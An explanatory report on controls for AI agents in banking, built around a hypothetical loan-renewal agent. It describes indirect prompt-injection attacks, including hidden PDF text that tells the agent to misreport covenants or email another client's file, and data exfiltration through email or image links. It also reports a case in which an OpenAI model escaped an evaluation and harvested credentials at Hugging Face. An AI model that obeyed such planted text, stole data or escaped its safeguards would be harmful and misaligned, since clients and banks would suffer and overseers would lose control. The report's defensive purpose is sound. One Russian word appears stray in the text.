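# Controls for AI agents in financial workflows: data access, prompt-injection testing, source attribution and tool-call limits

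## AI agents in financial workflows and the controls proposed for them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query, a document search, an email or a payment. Banks, brokers and insurers are using agents in processes such as credit review, payments and compliance checks. The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), a group of large European banks and insurers, describes this as a shift from "AI that answers" to "AI that acts" in *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026). A chatbot's mistake misleads the person who reads its answer, but an agent with access to live systems can send a customer's records to the wrong address or start a transfer before anyone has read its output.

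In response, practitioners have proposed limits on what an agent can read and do, tests before launch, and checks on its work before anyone relies on it. These proposals mainly concern agents that a firm runs on its own systems. Agents that customers use to access their own accounts are a separate problem, and banks treat them differently.

### How an agent works

A hypothetical bank renews several hundred commercial credit lines a year. For each one, an analyst collects the borrower's latest accounts, looks up its repayment history, checks whether it has kept the loan's covenants (financial conditions it agreed to), and writes a memo. A credit officer then uses the memo to decide whether to renew. The bank wants an AI agent to do everything up to that decision. One borrower is a furniture maker whose $2 million credit line expires in sixty days.

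The model at the centre of the agent only takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it turns that output into action. The software assembles an input from the bank's standing instructions, the task at hand and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model's reply may be a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function outside the model, such as a query to the loan system for the furniture maker's repayment history. The model cannot run the function itself, so the request goes to the tool gateway, the software between agent and tools that allows, holds or refuses each tool call. If the gateway allows it, the loan system runs the query and the software adds the result to the end of the input. The model then runs again on the longer text, and its next reply may be a search for the covenant terms. The cycle repeats,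 perhaps twenty or thirty times, until the reply is a finished memo or the software reaches a limit on steps.

What the agent has read usually stays in its input and affects each later step, so a figure misread at step four can lead to a wrong covenant test at step fifteen. The model only proposes actions, so what the agent can do in the bank's systems depends on the gateway and the credentials behind it. The loan system in the example has functions that extend a maturity date or release funds, and the gateway, not the agent's instructions, determines whether the agent can use them.

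Much of what the agent reads comes through retrieval, which means searching the firm's documents or records and placing the results in the model's input. In a common design, software splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search on the furniture maker's debt covenant should return both the clause in the loan agreement and the paragraph on exceptions in the bank's credit policy, but sometimes it will return only one.

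Retrieval gives the model facts it could not have learned in training, but does not restrict it to those facts. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and mitigations for financial firms, describes the answer as a combination of the retrieved text and what the model retained from training, which is why systems with retrieval still produce false statements. In one of its hypothetical cases, which is similar to the loan agent, a system summarising a loan application invents a prior bankruptcy, and the applicant unfairly loses the loan.

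Developers used to write separate code to connect an agent to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, replaces that with a common format. A small server in front of a tool, such as a bank's document store, lists the tool's functions and the parameters each one takes. The agent's software passes this list to the model and carries the model's calls back to the server. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use any tool that supports it. This creates a risk because the model reads the tool descriptions, which a third party may have written. The EFR therefore wants firms to keep an inventory of their MCP configurations, along with the models, plugins and memory stores their agents depend on.

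### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in material the agent reads. If only a bank's own analysts type requests to its loan agent, a direct attack would require a dishonest employee, but any borrower could attempt an indirect one. For example, a furniture maker that borrows from the bank could send its annual accounts as a PDF, with a sentence in the notes telling any AI system reading the file to report the debt covenant as met and leave out the auditor's doubts. If the sentence were in white type on a white page, a human reader wouldn't see it, but the software that extracts the text would still pick it up.

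The EFR's own examples are of this kind. In one, an invoice carries hidden instructions to delete audit logs after processing. In another, a competitor plants hidden prompts on a public website so that an insurer's market-analysis agent reports skewed conclusions. Such material is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written or altered. For the loan agent, this includes the borrower's accounts and emails, news articles about the furniture trade, and even a field in the bank's loan system if the borrower filled it in through an online form.

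The weakness comes from how a model processes text. The software joins the bank's instructions, the analyst's request, the retrieved passages and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes. Special markers show where the instructions end and a document begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model calculates its reply from the whole sequence. Developers train models to give more weight to text in the position reserved for instructions and to disregard commands inside documents. This training can lower the share of attacks that work, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will disregard every such command, so an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one succeeds.

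Databases once had a similar flaw. An attacker could type a command into the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program would pass it to the database to run. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database treats anything in the name field only as a name. Today's language models have no equally firm separation. Even if they did, it is not obvious what a bank would send through the second channel. The furniture maker's loan agreement is full of commands about what the borrower must deliver and by when, the credit policy is almost entirely commands, and the agent needs to apply both. Whether a sentence is an instruction to the agent depends on who wrote it and why, which the wording alone does not reveal.

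The first measure the EFR lists against indirect injection is to strip embedded instructions, hidden metadata and prompt-like patterns from documents before they reach the model. This should catch white text in a PDF, but it cannot catch everything, because a filter strict enough to remove every command would also remove the covenants. A bank can probably rely more on the EFR's measures that do not depend on recognising the attack, such as a restricted validator that reviews the agent's planned tool calls before they run.

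### What each control guards against

Most of the proposed controls are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong and that someone will sometimes succeed in misleading it. Several apply least privilege, an old principle of computer security that here means giving an agent only the data and powers its current task needs.

| Control | What it guards against | In the loan renewal |
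|---|---|---|
| Mapping the workflow | Harmful paths that nobody noticed before launch | Borrower emails reach the same agent that can write to the credit file |
| Limits on data | Exposure or misuse of records the task does not need | The agent opens another borrower's accounts |
| Limits on tool calls | Actions outside the task, or far too many of them | The agent extends the maturity date itself |
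| Prompt-injection tests | Attacks that work and that the bank does not know about | White type in a PDF changes the memo |
| Checks of tool calls in context | A permitted action in the wrong circumstances | An email goes to a valid address with the wrong attachment |
| Accuracy and consistency tests | Wrong answers, and answers that vary from run to run | The same file yields two different risk grades |
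| Source attribution | Statements with no support in the record | The memo mentions a bankruptcy that never happened |
| Deterministic checks | Wrong figures and broken rules | A covenant ratio does not match the accounts |
| Review of outputs | A flawed result taking effect | The officer signs a memo that omits the auditor's doubts |
| Monitoring, logs and a means of shutdown | Faults that appear only after launch | A new model version handles leases differently |

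In the table, source attribution means linking each statement in an output to the passage or record said to support it. A deterministic check is a test run by ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Review can include human approval, which means a named person must agree to an action before it takes effect.

The controls overlap on purpose. Suppose the hidden white text in the furniture maker's accounts leads the agent to report in its draft memo that the debt covenant is met. A deterministic check divides the borrower's cash earnings by the loan payments due, gets 1.05 where the covenant requires 1.20, and returns the memo. If the hidden instruction had only been to omit the auditor's doubts, the memo would have passed that check, and the bank would have depended on an officer opening the accounts. Overlap helps less when two controls share a weakness. Some firms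 use a model judge, a second language model that assesses the agent's action or output. If the judge reads the same PDF as the agent, it is exposed to the same hidden text.

Several of the controls would be necessary even if no one attacked the agents. FINOS notes that a model can give different answers to the same input, because it draws each token from a range of probable ones, and that a provider may change a model without telling its customers. A bank that tested its loan agent in March may be running a different model in June without knowing it.

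### Who proposed them, and with what standing

Five collections of guidance lie behind most of this, and practitioners had a large hand in all of them.

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, is the Linux Foundation's umbrella for financial services. FINOS (2024) announced a first draft of its AI governance framework in New York that October. Version 1.0 set out 30 risks and mitigations, and FINOS's *AI Governance Framework v2.0* (2025) added a catalogue devoted to agents. Version 3 is dated 26 October 2026. The framework groups risks as operational, security or regulatory, and maps its entries to rules and standards including the EU's AI Act and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. FINOS does not intend firms to adopt all of it, and suggests a screening method for identifying the risks that matter to a given use.

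The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a shared glossary. It credits both to a committee of financial authorities and an AI group within the industry's coordinating council. The framework adapts a general one from NIST, the US standards agency, to the operations, regulation and consumer-protection duties of financial firms. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from judging a proposed use to managing the system in operation, and firms of any size can scale it to their needs. The Treasury says it wants the sector to adopt AI faster and more widely, and it offers the framework partly for that purpose.

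One of Singapore's two sets of guidance comes from Project MindForge, a partnership between the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital-market firms and other partners. Its toolkit was published on 20 March 2026 and covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to the official announcement, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (Mondo Visione, 2026). The law firm Linklaters lists the 17 considerations in the project's handbook for executives. They start with the board's responsibilities and include an inventory of AI uses, checks on outside suppliers, testing before deployment, contingency plans and the control of later changes. In Linklaters' account, governance should grow with the risk, so a firm with one agent that drafts memos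 does not need all the controls that a firm with fifty agents in payments would.

The other Singaporean document is the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). Its cover is dated May 2025, but Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* gives the publication date as 24 March 2026. Ten banks contributed, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase. They started with more than thirty uses of generative AI in their own organisations, sorted these into seven categories such as coding, translation and document summaries, and identified 14 common risks. Four of the risks, in areas like cybersecurity, data loss and third-party risk, were outside the working group's field of data management, so the group recommended that the association's other committees address them. The handbook proposes nine kinds of guardrail for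 the remaining ten.

The EFR's paper, from June 2026, is the only one of the five that deals with agents alone. Security specialists from European banks and insurers wrote it after a series of workshops, for boards and senior managers. It describes six risks:

- agents that use tools beyond their intended scope;
- indirect prompt injection;
- weaknesses in third-party components;
- human oversight that erodes as an agent's autonomy grows;
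- stored memories that reinforce bias or carry planted information;
- market disturbances when many agents react to the same signal.

For each risk, the EFR gives a banking example, an insurance example and a list of possible controls. To keep a refund agent from paying a stranger, for instance, it suggests using a rules engine to block any refund that changes the beneficiary's account number or exceeds a set amount. It warns against relying on the model's own reasoning to block such refunds.

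The bank with the loan agent would use these documents for different purposes. The EFR and FINOS documents are the most technical. Both cover tool calls and prompt injection, and FINOS also covers false statements and unstable models. MindForge is more useful for deciding who is accountable for the agent and what must happen before and after launch, and the Treasury's framework covers similar topics for American firms. The Singapore banks' handbook is mainly useful for the memo, since it covers hallucination, accuracy and human oversight, and one of its two worked cases is document summaries. It is less useful for assessing what the agent might do after reading a malicious PDF, because cybersecurity was left to another committee.

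All five frameworks are voluntary. The EFR says its recommendations do not bind even the institutions that contributed, and it was still seeking its members' feedback before advocating adoption. Supervisors set separate expectations, some of which now address agents directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that MAS issued guidelines of this kind on 7 October 2026. The voluntary frameworks draw their authority from the people behind them, who run or defend such systems. They are therefore good evidence of what informed practitioners consider prudent, but weaker evidence that the controls work. The EFR reports no tests of the measures it recommends, and says the likelihood and impact of these risks are hard to assess at this stage.

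### What banks do now

American banks have already had to respond to AI agents they did not deploy. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report from October, describes customers who give an AI assistant their login details and access to their accounts, against most banks' rules. Morgan Stanley has begun to block such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Many banks cannot tell whether an agent is following the customer's wishes, or whether the customer gave it access at all. Most have therefore authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, so that agents can see balances and transactions but not act on them.

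A bank can control only how a customer's agent gets access to its systems. For its own agent, it also controls the choice of model, the instructions and the material the agent reads, though not the inner workings of the model, which it has probably bought from someone else. The frameworks can therefore set many more requirements for the bank's own agent.

An incident outside banking drew attention to those internal agents. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI then said that its models had done this during an evaluation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). No financial firm was directly affected, but Crosman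 treated the intrusion as a warning to banks that deploy agents (*OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, 2026).

Several banks afterwards set up internal teams to examine their systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). Four people familiar with the matter said that a number of US banks now limit what their own agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems, and are getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity. Two of them added that banks restrict agents' credentials, manage agents through existing identity and access programmes, and keep test environments apart from the systems that run daily operations. Only one source described limits on how long an agent may keep working, passwords and records kept out of its reach, and fallback plans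 in case a bank has to shut an agent down.

These measures closely fit the incident at Hugging Face, where the intruder had escaped from a test, used credentials it found, and had a whole weekend to work. For the loan agent, they would mean ending each session after, say, an hour, storing no password to the payments system anywhere the agent can search, and ensuring that analysts can still prepare a renewal by hand. They would do much less to stop the agent from describing a broken covenant as sound in a memo, which it can write in a few minutes without leaving the systems it is allowed to use.

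Reuters' sources are anonymous and speak of "several" banks, so it is unclear how widely any of this has spread. One source said the incident had also discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

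## Mapping the workflow and its possible harms

Before a bank can limit an agent's access, it must list the inputs the agent reads, the data stores it can search, the tools it can call, and every person or system that receives anything from it. The bank then marks which inputs are untrusted, which data are confidential, and which actions cannot be undone.

The entries have to be fine-grained. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is allowed to take there. "Loan system" is therefore too broad an entry, because one login might cover both looking up a repayment history and extending a maturity date, which need separate lines. Following a few finished cases from the first email to the signed memo also helps, because people take shortcuts that aren't in any design document.

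### The loan-renewal agent

The bank that lends to the furniture maker has extended its agent to all its commercial lending, and the agent now prepares 400 loan renewals a month. The example and its figures are invented. The agent reads borrowers' PDFs and emails, queries account records, and computes debt service coverage, which is net operating income divided by annual debt payments. It drafts a credit memo and emails borrowers for missing documents. It may propose a new credit limit but cannot put one into effect in the loan system.

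| Part of the workflow | Role | Could an outsider have written it? | Confidential? | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' PDFs | Input | Yes | Yes | – |
| Borrowers' emails | Input | Yes | Yes | – |
| Account records | Data store, reached by a query tool | In fields the borrower filled in | Yes | Reading changes no record |
| Loan agreements | Data store | In part, by the borrower's lawyers | Yes | – |
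| Credit policy | Data store | No | Internal | – |
| Last year's memo | Data store | In part, if it repeats the borrower's words | Yes | – |
| Coverage calculation | Tool | It uses figures from the PDFs | Yes | Yes, by running it again |
| Draft credit memo | Tool; the credit officer receives the result | In part | Yes | Yes, until the officer relies on it |
| Email for missing papers | Tool; the borrower receives the result | – | It should contain nothing about other clients | No |
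| Proposed credit limit | Tool; the credit officer receives the result | – | Yes | Yes, until someone books it |
| Model provider | Recipient of the agent's whole input | – | Yes | No |

Last year's memo is easy to mark wrongly because it sits in the bank's own files but may contain text the agent copied from a borrower's PDF. That text is still the borrower's. Old decisions can also mislead the agent without any attacker. The EFR describes a credit agent that stores past rejections and judges new cases against them, so its decisions converge on narrow patterns. The model provider is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in any tool call, but if the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives everything the agent reads.

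The bank picks two threats from this map to judge its controls against: a hidden instruction in a PDF to retrieve another client's file, and the agent misreading an income figure.

### Untrusted content, private data and a way out

Suppose the hidden text in the furniture maker's accounts is an instruction to fetch the file of a named competitor, also a client of the bank, and attach it to the next email. The agent reads the PDF and queries the competitor's records with a tool it uses every day. Its credentials allow the query because they cover every commercial borrower. It then uses its everyday email tool to send the file to the furniture maker, along with a request for a missing tax return.

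In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names the combination that makes this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs the untrusted content to get instructions to the model, the private data to have something to steal, and the external channel to get it out. Willison therefore advises people who connect their own tools to avoid combining all three.

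Willison names 17 products in which this kind of attack had worked, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three ingredients in a single set of tools, which could read public reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes. These cases show that the attack works on real products, but not how often criminals use it. A post in Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a browser.

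Vendors mostly fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. That requires finding every route, and email is only the most visible one. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request can send data out, including one that loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. If the credit officer reads the memo in a program that loads images from the web, the agent could put a client's data into an image's address, and opening the memo would send it. The bank's map would then need to include another recipient.

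A few months later the technology company Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it changes state (alters something outside itself) or communicates externally.

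If a task needs all three, the agent should not run without supervision, which means human approval or another reliable check.

The loan agent has all three. Meta illustrates the remedies with a hypothetical email assistant, but they suit the bank less well. The email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but the loan agent has to read borrowers' accounts. The assistant could also work without private data, but the loan agent's memo would then lack a repayment history. The последний remedy is to let the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. A list of trusted recipients wouldn't protect the bank, because the borrower is both the intended recipient and the possible attacker, so the agent could send a stolen file to an approved address.

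The bank could still check outgoing emails or keep other clients' files out of the session. It could also split the work between one session that reads the PDFs and a fresh one that queries the records. This would help only if the first session passes on figures and dates in fixed fields, because a free-text summary can contain the planted instruction.

### Harm when no data leave

The trifecta addresses data theft. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a newsletter issue on Meta's proposal, Willison acknowledged that the trifecta leaves out other, nastier results of prompt injection, and welcomed Meta's addition of "changing state" to cover them. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change state as safe, but Willison soon objected, in a Hacker News thread on that issue, that this combination can do harm even without private data. The objection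 is sound, because an agent with no access to client records could send borrowers false payment instructions if it reads outsiders' emails and can send its own from the bank's address.

Neither rule covers the misread income figure, because that error doesn't require an attacker. The furniture maker has $420,000 in net operating income and $400,000 in annual debt payments, so its coverage is 1.05, below the required 1.20. The accounts show last year's income, $500,000, in the next column. If the agent uses that figure, it calculates coverage of 1.25 and the memo describes the borrower as healthy. This can happen without any data leaving the bank or any tool malfunctioning.

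Meta says its rule does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. The rule also excludes prompt-injection outcomes that Meta calls lower-consequence, such as misinformation in the agent's response. Treating misinformation as lower-consequence suits a personal email assistant better than a lender. The loan agent's response is the credit memo, and a false memo can lead the bank to renew a $2 million line that it should have cut.

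Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at Deloitte, a firm that advises banks, describe three similar harms, all hypothetical. A loan agent declines applicants without a clear rationale, which could breach fair-lending law. A payment-routing agent gets round its limits and misallocates funds. An agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule and passes the error on to the agents that look for money laundering. These cases can suggest harms to include in a map, but they don't show how common such failures are.

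### Ranking the actions

A finished map has too many entries for the bank to guard them all equally. If a person had to approve every tool call, 400 renewals a month at 25 calls each would require 10,000 approvals, and nobody would read them carefully. Goss and colleagues warn that involving a human at every step could defeat the purpose of using an agent. The bank therefore ranks actions by how much harm they could do, whether it can reverse them, and who bears the loss.

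The size of a harm is the damage from one error multiplied by the number of times the error happens before anyone notices. If one borrower in twenty uses accounting software whose layout confuses the agent, the misread column will affect 20 memos a month, and 60 before a quarterly review.

Actions can usually be reversed only for a limited time. A draft memo can be corrected without harm until the officer relies on it. A booked credit limit is easy to lower the same day, but much harder to lower after the borrower has drawn the money. An email cannot be undone once it is sent. Reading a record also carries risk, because anything that enters the agent's input can be included in any later message in the same session.

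The bank is less likely to find out about a loss that falls on someone else. When it lends too much, the loss eventually appears in its own books. When an agent understates a sound borrower's income and the bank refuses to renew, the borrower loses its credit and the bank records no loss. If a competitor's file goes to the furniture maker, the competitor may never learn of it. Actions that can hurt outsiders therefore deserve a higher rank than the bank's own potential losses would suggest.

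The rank then determines how much the agent may do alone. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce (agents that buy, sell and pay), distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent only advises. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At level 2 it acts within a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3 people set only goals and constraints. The levels describe whole agents, but they are more useful to a bank if it assigns one to each action.

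| Action, highest rank first | Worst likely result | Way back | Who bears the loss | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a credit limit | A loan the borrower cannot repay | Poor once the borrower draws the money | The bank | None; the agent has no such tool |
| Email a borrower | Another client's file leaves the bank | None | The other client, then the bank | Level 1: standard requests only; a person releases the rest |
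| Propose a credit limit | The officer accepts a wrong limit | Good until booking | The bank, or the borrower if the limit is too low | Level 0 |
| Draft the memo | The officer relies on a false statement | Good until the decision | The bank or the borrower | Level 0 |
| Query account records | The wrong client's data enter the session | None within the session | The other client | Level 2, within set limits |
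| Compute coverage | A wrong ratio | Run it again | Nobody, until someone uses it | Level 2 |

The split between proposing and booking follows the EFR's recommendation that, for irreversible actions, one step should prepare a change and a separate step should make it final. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, goes further. In its oversight report for 2027, it suggests, among other practices, giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

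### Checking the map for gaps

People who draw up a map tend to list the harms they already have in mind, so the bank should compare it with lists that others have made. FINRA supplies a short one. In a post from January 2026, Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, sorts the agents that member firms are beginning to explore into six types:

- conversational agents;
- software development agents;
- fraud detection and prevention agents;
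- agents that watch for market abuse and money laundering;
- process automation agents;
- trade execution agents.

The loan agent is mainly a process automation agent, but it also does some of what other types of agent do. It acts as a conversational agent when it emails a borrower, and a careless phrase might read as a promise to renew the loan. Like a fraud agent, it will also come across accounts that look forged, but the map doesn't show anyone it can report them to. The bank should add its fraud team as a recipient. Otherwise the agent may email the borrower to ask about the odd figures, which would warn a dishonest borrower.

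Ruppert also lists risks, including agents that exceed their authority, reasoning that is hard to audit, and general-purpose agents that lack industry knowledge. The last could explain the misread income figure, since an analyst who knows how accounts are laid out would be less likely to take the figure from the wrong column.

The survey by Mao and colleagues is more useful for attacks. It groups threats under agent integrity, transaction authorization, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. To find attack paths, its authors listed the layers of an agent system, such as reasoning, tools and settlement, and asked of each ordered pair whether a compromise in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the other's own defences. They arrived at twelve paths and consider four of them the most immediate:

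- an injected prompt triggers a transaction;
- false data from a tool corrupt a decision;
- a tool changes the details of a transaction after the agent has decided on it;
- a compromised plugin silently alters transactions.

In the third path, the agent writes a correct email, but a faulty or compromised email tool sends it to a different address. The bank's map lists the tool but not who maintains it. The bank should add the maintainer of every tool to the map.

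Much of the survey concerns agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets and pay without approval for each transaction, so paths such as colluding to drain an escrow account do not apply to loan renewals. The survey also labels two of the twelve paths speculative. It leaves out ordinary hallucination unless it has specific consequences for financial security, so a bank that used only this list would miss the misread income figure.

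One lesson from the survey that does apply here is that the most damaging campaigns are often cumulative, made up of steps that each look plausible. If the bank gave a lighter review to increases under $50,000, a borrower could request four increases of $45,000 in a year and gain $180,000 without a full review. The bank should therefore rank a proposed limit by the total increase over the year as well as by the latest request.

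## Limiting the data an agent can reach

The query tool on the bank's map can open any commercial borrower's file, although each renewal concerns only one company. The bank processes 400 renewals a month and renews each borrower once a year, so an instruction hidden in a single PDF could get the agent to open any of about 4,800 files. To limit that access, the bank first has to decide whose rights the agent uses when it requests a record.

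### Whose authority the agent uses

If the bank gives the agent its own login, with access to everything the job might require, anyone who can set the agent a task can use it to read records they could not open themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the HR database and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so the employee gets the list.

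Alternatively, the agent could be given the same rights as the person who started the task. The salary request would then fail, but people hold many rights that a particular task does not need. If a senior officer who can book credit limits starts a renewal, the agent can book limits too.

A stricter rule allows only what the agent's role and the user's rights both permit. AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI*, a cloud vendor's guidance for financial firms, recommends a similar approach, in which the agent has its own identity and narrow permissions and is also limited by the permissions of whoever calls it. The log should record both identities so the bank can tell which employee was behind a query and whether that person or the software opened the file.

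The salary example is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its rights on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

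The compiler had one right from its user and another from its own permission, but could not specify which applied to which file. Blocking the billing file by name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Each new rule either created a security hole or broke a legitimate program, and by Hardy's last count the test for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler could write the output only there.

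An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an improper request can arrive inside a document and a probabilistic model then determines whether the agent acts on it. The person whose rights the agent uses may not know about the request.

For this reason even the overlap of agent and user is too wide for the loan agent. Analysts at the bank specialise by industry, so the analyst who handles the furniture maker also handles its competitor and may open both files. The bank needs a third condition, which is what the task requires:

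files the agent may open = A ∩ U ∩ T

Suppose the agent's role covers 4,800 borrowers' files (A), the analyst using it may open 60 files (U), and the task needs one (T). If the agent can reach every file in both A and U, it can still read the competitor's file, because that file is among the analyst's 60. Limiting the agent to files that are also in T excludes the competitor's file.

T is usually the hardest of the three to write down. Surapani and colleagues note that an instruction such as "summarize and send the report" states a goal without any limits that software could check. Common permission formats don't help much, since a permission to read files does not record which files, for what purpose or who may see them. Loan renewals are an easy case because the bank's renewal queue already names the borrower. The gateway should take the name from that queue and never from the model. *Capability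 Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) explains that if a model can set or widen its own scope, an injection that corrupts the request can also corrupt the scope.

Rights can also spread when one agent passes work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent hands that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that models are particularly prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Each handover should therefore narrow the rights it passes on. If the loan agent uses a helper to read PDFs, the helper needs no access to account records.

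Official guidance on agent identity is recent. In February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* gives 2 April as the deadline for comments. For American financial firms, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says in its *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* that the framework the Treasury presented already covers nonhuman identities and role-based access.

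### Limits by customer, record, field and time

The bank can put the task's limits into an access token, a short-lived digital pass that the loan system checks with every query. (It is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.) The token for the furniture maker's renewal might work as follows.

| Limit | What the token allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The furniture maker | The competitor |
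| Record | Repayment history, loan agreement, last year's memo | The owner's personal account at the same bank |
| Field | Amounts due, amounts paid, dates | The owner's date of birth and tax number |
| Time | One hour, or until the memo is finished if that is sooner | A query the next morning |

FINOS also suggests tighter limits outside business hours and for customers who have privacy flags or whose data must stay in a particular jurisdiction.

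Many firms seem to grant far more access than this. In *AI Security in Financial Services*, Brauchler (2026) writes that the security consultancy NCC Group says it regularly finds AI systems at banks, insurers and asset managers with broader permissions than their purpose requires, stored credentials for internal applications, and standing access to sensitive customer data. It also finds privileges that spread from one system to the next. NCC Group gives no counts or client names, and it sells the testing it recommends. Its findings are still a useful checklist, since an ordinary review of the agent's login would reveal each of these problems.

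An expiry time alone doesn't end an agent's access when its work ends. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a worker agent that keeps a live token after the user has cancelled the task. If the analyst cancels the renewal after five minutes, a one-hour token stays valid for another fifty-five, so the bank should also tie the token to the state of the renewal. Permission changes and revocations should also interrupt running agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. It warns that helpers can carry on after someone has shut down the agent that started them.

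### Applying permissions before the search

The access token protects the loan system, but the agent also searches documents that the bank has copied into an index. The copies do not automatically keep the originals' permissions. FINOS's *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems* describes how to restore them. When software splits a document into passages, it tags each passage with the permissions of its source. At query time, it compares those tags with the user's rights and sends the model only the passages the user is allowed to read.

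The order of these steps affects both secrecy and quality. Suppose the search first picks the ten passages closest to "minimum debt service coverage" from all 4,800 loan agreements, then discards those the token does not cover. Banks word covenants almost identically across agreements, so all ten may belong to other borrowers, leaving the agent with nothing. If the software filters first, it ranks only the furniture maker's passages, and the right clause should appear near the top.

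Filtering the finished answer is even weaker, because the model has already read the other clients' passages and may have blended them into a sentence such as "comparable local manufacturers earn a margin of 9%", which would pass a search for client names. FINOS includes response filtering as one of several layers, but acknowledges that it is hard to stop a model from revealing restricted material through synthesis. FINOS also strongly discourages writing access rules into the agent's instructions, because attackers can easily get round them.

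Filtering before the search also has weaknesses. A source system may restrict a single paragraph or database cell, while the index can tag only whole passages. The index's copy of the permissions can also be out of date. If the index copies permissions every Friday, an analyst who leaves the furniture team on Monday can search the team's files for four more days. Checking the live source at every query avoids this delay but slows the agent down. FINOS advises firms to compare the index's permissions with the source's periodically and to search the logs for answers that drew on documents the user had no right to open.

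### Masking and tokenisation

Some records needed for a task also contain unnecessary details. Masking hides part of a value, so that an account number becomes "ending in 4471". FINOS describes a filter that redacts the full number from a chatbot's reply before the customer sees it. The loan agent would benefit more from masking the data before they reach the model provider.

Tokenisation replaces the value with a stand-in, such as "Guarantor-7", and a separate system keeps the list linking stand-ins to real names. The agent can still see that Guarantor-7 appears in two loan agreements, which masking might obscure. After the model finishes, the bank's software restores the real name in the memo.

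Neither method can hide the figures the agent has to work with. The agent cannot calculate coverage without the borrower's income and debt payments, and a reader who knows the local furniture trade might identify the company from those two numbers. Masking also works only when the software recognises the value. It can find an account number in its own database field every time, but it may miss the same number in a scanned letter if the number has a space in an odd place.

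### Departments and client memories

Banks maintain information barriers to keep one department's confidential information from reaching another. For example, if the lending team knows that the furniture maker is about to buy a listed rival, the bank's share traders must not find out. An index shared by both departments would breach that barrier, even if nobody meant to look.

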